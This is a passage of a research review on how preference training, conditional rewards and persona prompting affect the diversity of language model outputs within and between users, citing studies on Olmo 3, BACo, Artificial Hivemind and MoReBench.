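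They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the tasks from which Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP. On paper titles, ROUGE-1 was 51.2 for a model trained on everyone's data, 51.6 with the best choice of retrieved examples, and 53.8 with the full method. The full method's score fell to 50.7 without the stored user prefix. Learned information about a user can therefore improve generated text more than retrieved examples do, which suggests that the problem in Rezk and colleagues' tests came from the rewards or the decoding.

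The training target also differs from that of RLHF. Suppose a researcher phrases 30% of their titles as questions. A model that imitated this researcher perfectly would do the same. If the researcher instead picked the question title in 30% of comparisons, and the reference model wrote both kinds equally often, reward optimisation at β = 0.1 would produce a question about once in 4,800 titles. In principle, imitation can preserve the variety in a user's writing, though a finite history may not show all of it.

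Cao and colleagues measured accuracy, rating errors and ROUGE, so their results don't show whether the trained model preserves that variety. They warn that personalised models can fit a user's past behaviour too closely and that giving extra weight to recent records may further narrow what the user sees.

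## Measured outputs: variety within and between users

Most direct measurements of variety come from ordinary chat models, or from models given a description of the user in the prompt, not from policies trained on personal rewards. These measurements are still relevant to such policies, which start from the same kind of reference model and depend on what that model already writes.

### Variety lost before reward training

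Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They compared 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, generating 16 answers to each prompt. The Think and Instruct branches go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The RL-Zero branch applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, which has learned only to continue text. The table shows how the average embedding distance between answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's.

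| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think learned from the reasoning of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when a model loses its variety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity. Instruct recovered a median of 40% of that loss, so varied examples can apparently restore some diversity.

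The loss was larger on prompts about contested subjects. On PRISM's prompts, Think lost 78% of its diversity after all three stages. According to a classifier, Think's answers to these prompts still tended to contradict one another, more than Instruct's did, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

In creative writing, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, and the finished Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. Think's vocabulary became much more varied at the same time, so counting distinct word sequences would have given the opposite result. An automated judge also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Losing variety is harmless when the lost answers were wrong. On one programming test, less than 10% of the decline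 in variety came from narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from removing mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the decline came from narrowing among correct answers.

### What a personal reward can bring back

A conditional reward inherits these losses because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives some kind of answer with probability 0.001, and a user's policy should give it half the time. At β = 0.1, the answer's reward must exceed that of the usual answers by

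0.1 × ln(0.999 / 0.001) = 0.69

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of this size means that a user picks the rare answer over a usual one two times in three, so in theory a fairly mild preference is enough to restore the rare answer. At β = 1, the gap would have to be 6.9, and the user would have to pick the rare answer 999 times in 1,000.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and in practice the policy seldom produces the rare kind during training. If it samples 16 answers to a prompt, there is a 1.6% chance that any of them is of the rare kind, and it would take about 700 samples to raise that chance to 50%. The same problem affects the reward model, because someone who judged 67 sets of four answers to such prompts, all sampled from this reference model, would have only a 24% chance of seeing the rare kind.

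A reward that restores the answer can easily overshoot. At β = 0.1, a user who picks the rare kind 62% of the time gets it in about 12% of outputs, and a user who picks it 71% of the time gets it in 89%. At 80%, nearly every output is of the rare kind, so one narrow policy has replaced another. Variety across users then increases only if other users keep the usual answers or favour different rare ones.

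A broader reference model would make rare answers easier to find. Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, 2026) sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions and human preferences. The base version gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the trained version gave 2.58, but a reward model scored the base version's answers lower in quality, at 1.28 compared with 7.62.

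The BACo method lets the base model and the trained model write an answer together. One rule uses the base model for the next word when many continuations are plausible under that model, and another leaves function words such as "and" to the trained model. The best combination of rules improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest other method that needs no retraining. A personal reward could be used to choose among these more varied answers, although the evaluation measured general quality, not individual tastes. Using a less trained reference model throughout would sacrifice more quality. In the Olmo family, the RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

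### Simulated people who differ

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested ten small open models in five pairs. One model in each pair had an extra stage of training on human or AI preferences. Each model simulated 150 people, and each simulated person chose a colour twice for each of the same 199 words, such as "chalk".

Murthy and colleagues measured how much each simulated person varies by comparing that person's two choices, and how much the population varies by comparing different people's choices. Their score is the average absolute difference between these two quantities, divided by √2. Real people scored 15.82 in an earlier experiment, and no model scored as high. Preference-trained models generally scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without that training. The estimated effect of preference training was −0.495. If that is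 on the same scale as the human score, it is small, and preference training may explain little of the difference between models and people.

The score is closer to between-user variety than to population variety. It is zero both when everyone always picks the same colour and when everyone draws at random from the same wide range of colours. A model can therefore score low even when its combined output is varied.

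Murthy and colleagues simulated different people by putting a race, gender, home town, age and occupation in the prompt. As controls, they used unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and the same sentences with the words scrambled. They report that the controls increased diversity more than the personas did. Some of the variation between personas may therefore come from merely changing the prompt, rather than from what the model infers about the person. Tests of personal rewards need a similar control, such as policies trained on rewards fitted to randomly shuffled choices.

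In a second task, real and simulated people judged which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third. Real people's answers suggested distinct groups with different concepts, especially of politicians. Most models showed little sign of such groups, even though two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people did. Counting disagreements alone would therefore have made the models look as diverse as people, although the simulated people did not differ consistently in how they understood the concepts.

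### Personas can narrow what one user sees

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured variety within and between simulated people separately in a creative task. GPT-4o played each participant, proposing ten fitness products one at a time with its earlier ideas visible. Descriptions of ordinary people made ideas differ more between participants but made each participant's own ideas more alike.

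Conditional rewards should produce the same pattern at small β, but for a different reason. Deng and colleagues argue that the persona stays in the prompt and influences every idea, and that earlier ideas also make later ones more similar to them. They reduced repetition by having the model draft short titles, revise them to differ more, and then write out the ideas. With ordinary personas, this method produced more diverse ideas than human participants did. This is encouraging evidence that a system can adapt to a user without repeating itself, at least within a conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether the same user would get a different list in a new conversation.

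In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in personality-style scores, while repeated conversations with the same persona explained about 7%. But the personas were designed to differ in intensity, and making them more extreme would raise the first percentage without changing how varied each persona's answers were. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that a "creative persona" prompt raised originality scores and made them vary more. However, the spread of scores doesn't measure how much the ideas differ, since responses with the same idea can get different scores and ten very different stories can all score equally well.

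*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) tries to choose or generate more varied sets of personas to think of unusual uses for objects. With standard personas, a prompt designed to enhance creativity moved ideas closer to the objects' common uses by cosine distance but farther away by two other measures, so the result depends heavily on the measure. None of the three measures how much two personas' ideas for the same object differ.

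A persona may change the output without making it suit a real person. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hu and Collier's finding that attributes such as those in persona prompts usually explain less than 10% of the variation in people's annotations. The paper hypothesises that personas help most on questions where people's answers vary widely, and least where most people agree, because the model's default answer is usually a good prediction in those cases.

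Persona prompting gives only indirect evidence about reward conditioning, because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas reward training changes the policy and magnifies differences in reward by 1/β. A reward fitted to someone's choices can also capture tastes that a written description omits. In the paper-title test by Cao and colleagues, putting a written profile in the prompt gave a ROUGE-1 score of 49.1, lower than with no information about the user, while their learned user vectors raised the score. Prompting can therefore understate how well training could adapt a model to users, and it can't show how much reward training would sharpen each user's policy.

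### Similar answers from different models

Users can't recover variety by switching chatbots if every chatbot gives much the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar the answers are, using open-ended requests from real chatbot users. The researchers drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and measured similarity with embeddings, where a score of 1 indicates the same meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two related models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

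Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggested.

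Neither study has a usable human baseline. People might also give similar answers to many of these requests. Comparing time to a river, for example, is a very old metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The river metaphor also illustrates which alternatives a personal reward could reinforce. Jiang and colleagues' plot of metaphors about time seemed to show two main groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original study's models, and found a river in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. The other alternatives were numerous but individually rare. If one model used the weaving metaphor 3.3% of the time, 16 samples would have about a 42% chance of including it, so training with a personal reward could reinforce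 it far more easily than an answer with a probability of 0.001. But the 3.3% is an average over many models, and some may never use the metaphor.

Rewording the request increased the diversity of embeddings but did not clearly increase the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in the embeddings of one model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be chance. A personal policy that changed only tone and vocabulary could likewise appear to add variety between users while giving everyone the same idea.

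Errors in reward models may also narrow outputs. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings of each answer and found that reward models agreed less with the average rating when answers were similar in quality or when raters disagreed. The lower agreement on answers of similar quality is partly statistical, since even a good but noisy score correlates less with ratings that span a narrow range. Still, training magnifies any false difference in reward between equally good answers, and conditioning on the user wouldn't help if every user's reward contained the same error.

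### People who write with assistants

Similar outputs matter most if they make people's own work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several controlled studies of this effect. Padmakumar and He found that writing with an instruction-tuned model made essays by different authors less diverse. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, although each participant felt more productive. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools raised individual productivity while the range of topics across science narrowed.

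An assistant adapted to each writer might reduce this convergence by suggesting different things to different people, but the convergence might remain if the assistant changed only the style of its suggestions.

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a writing experiment to compare the diversity of ideas across writers who have no AI help, one general assistant or two assistants with specialised roles. The second assistant could expose writers to a wider range of ideas, but its role doesn't depend on each writer's tastes, so the experiment doesn't test personalisation.

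*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) tested personalised assistance and reported that it reduced writers' autonomy and sense of ownership. Two researchers also scored the resulting texts on nine qualities. The personalised group scored higher on precision (the choice of specific words), and the other eight differences were not statistically significant. The researchers rated each text separately, so the scores can't show whether personalisation made the texts less alike. To find out, a study could give one group a shared assistant and another group personal ones, set everyone the same writing task, and compare the similarity of texts within each group. It would also need to check quality, since a poor personal assistant could make texts differ by adding errors.

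### Do questions of value need varied answers?

The case for preserving variety seems strongest for moral questions, on which thoughtful people disagree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, tested whether training methods that aim for varied answers do better on such questions. They used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed, human-written marking criteria. Its Public part covers everyday dilemmas, and its Theory part requires reasoning within a named ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics.

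The table compares four methods that maximise reward with FlowRL, which trains the model to give each answer a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. A small model trained to imitate GPT-5's marking supplied the rewards. Each score in the table is the average for eight answers.

| Method | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
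| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

DAPO, a reward-maximising method, did best throughout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't inherently require algorithms that preserve diversity. However, PPO and GRPO also maximise reward, and both did worse than FlowRL in every column. DAPO's lead over GRPO was larger than its lead over FlowRL, so the details of an algorithm seem to matter more here than whether it aims for variety. FlowRL's target is another exponential tilt. It starts from an even spread over all answers instead of from a reference model, and it too becomes narrow if the tilt is steep.

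The scoring gives no credit for variety, so eight copies of one good answer get the same average as eight different answers of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues also plotted high-scoring answers to six problems and found that answers to the moral problems were more tightly clustered than answers to the mathematical ones. The marking criteria may explain this. If they reward an answer for considering everyone affected, the best answers will all cover the same points.

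*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, apparently a revised version of the study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, concludes more cautiously that the results don't mean diversity is unimportant, and that researchers should examine the rewards for each task to find out whether it needs diversity-preserving training. This conclusion is better supported, because the experiment used one set of criteria per dilemma and no information about users' values.

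A model can also represent different views within a single answer, which Dhingra distinguishes from variety across answers. Someone who asks for an overview of a moral dispute could get every major position in one reply and not need a different reply next time. Measured by embedding distances between repeated answers, this would count as a lack of diversity. A narrow policy may also work well for someone who wants advice within one ethical framework, as long as people with other frameworks get different advice. MoReBench's Theory scores measure how well models reason within each framework, but not how much their advice differs between frameworks.
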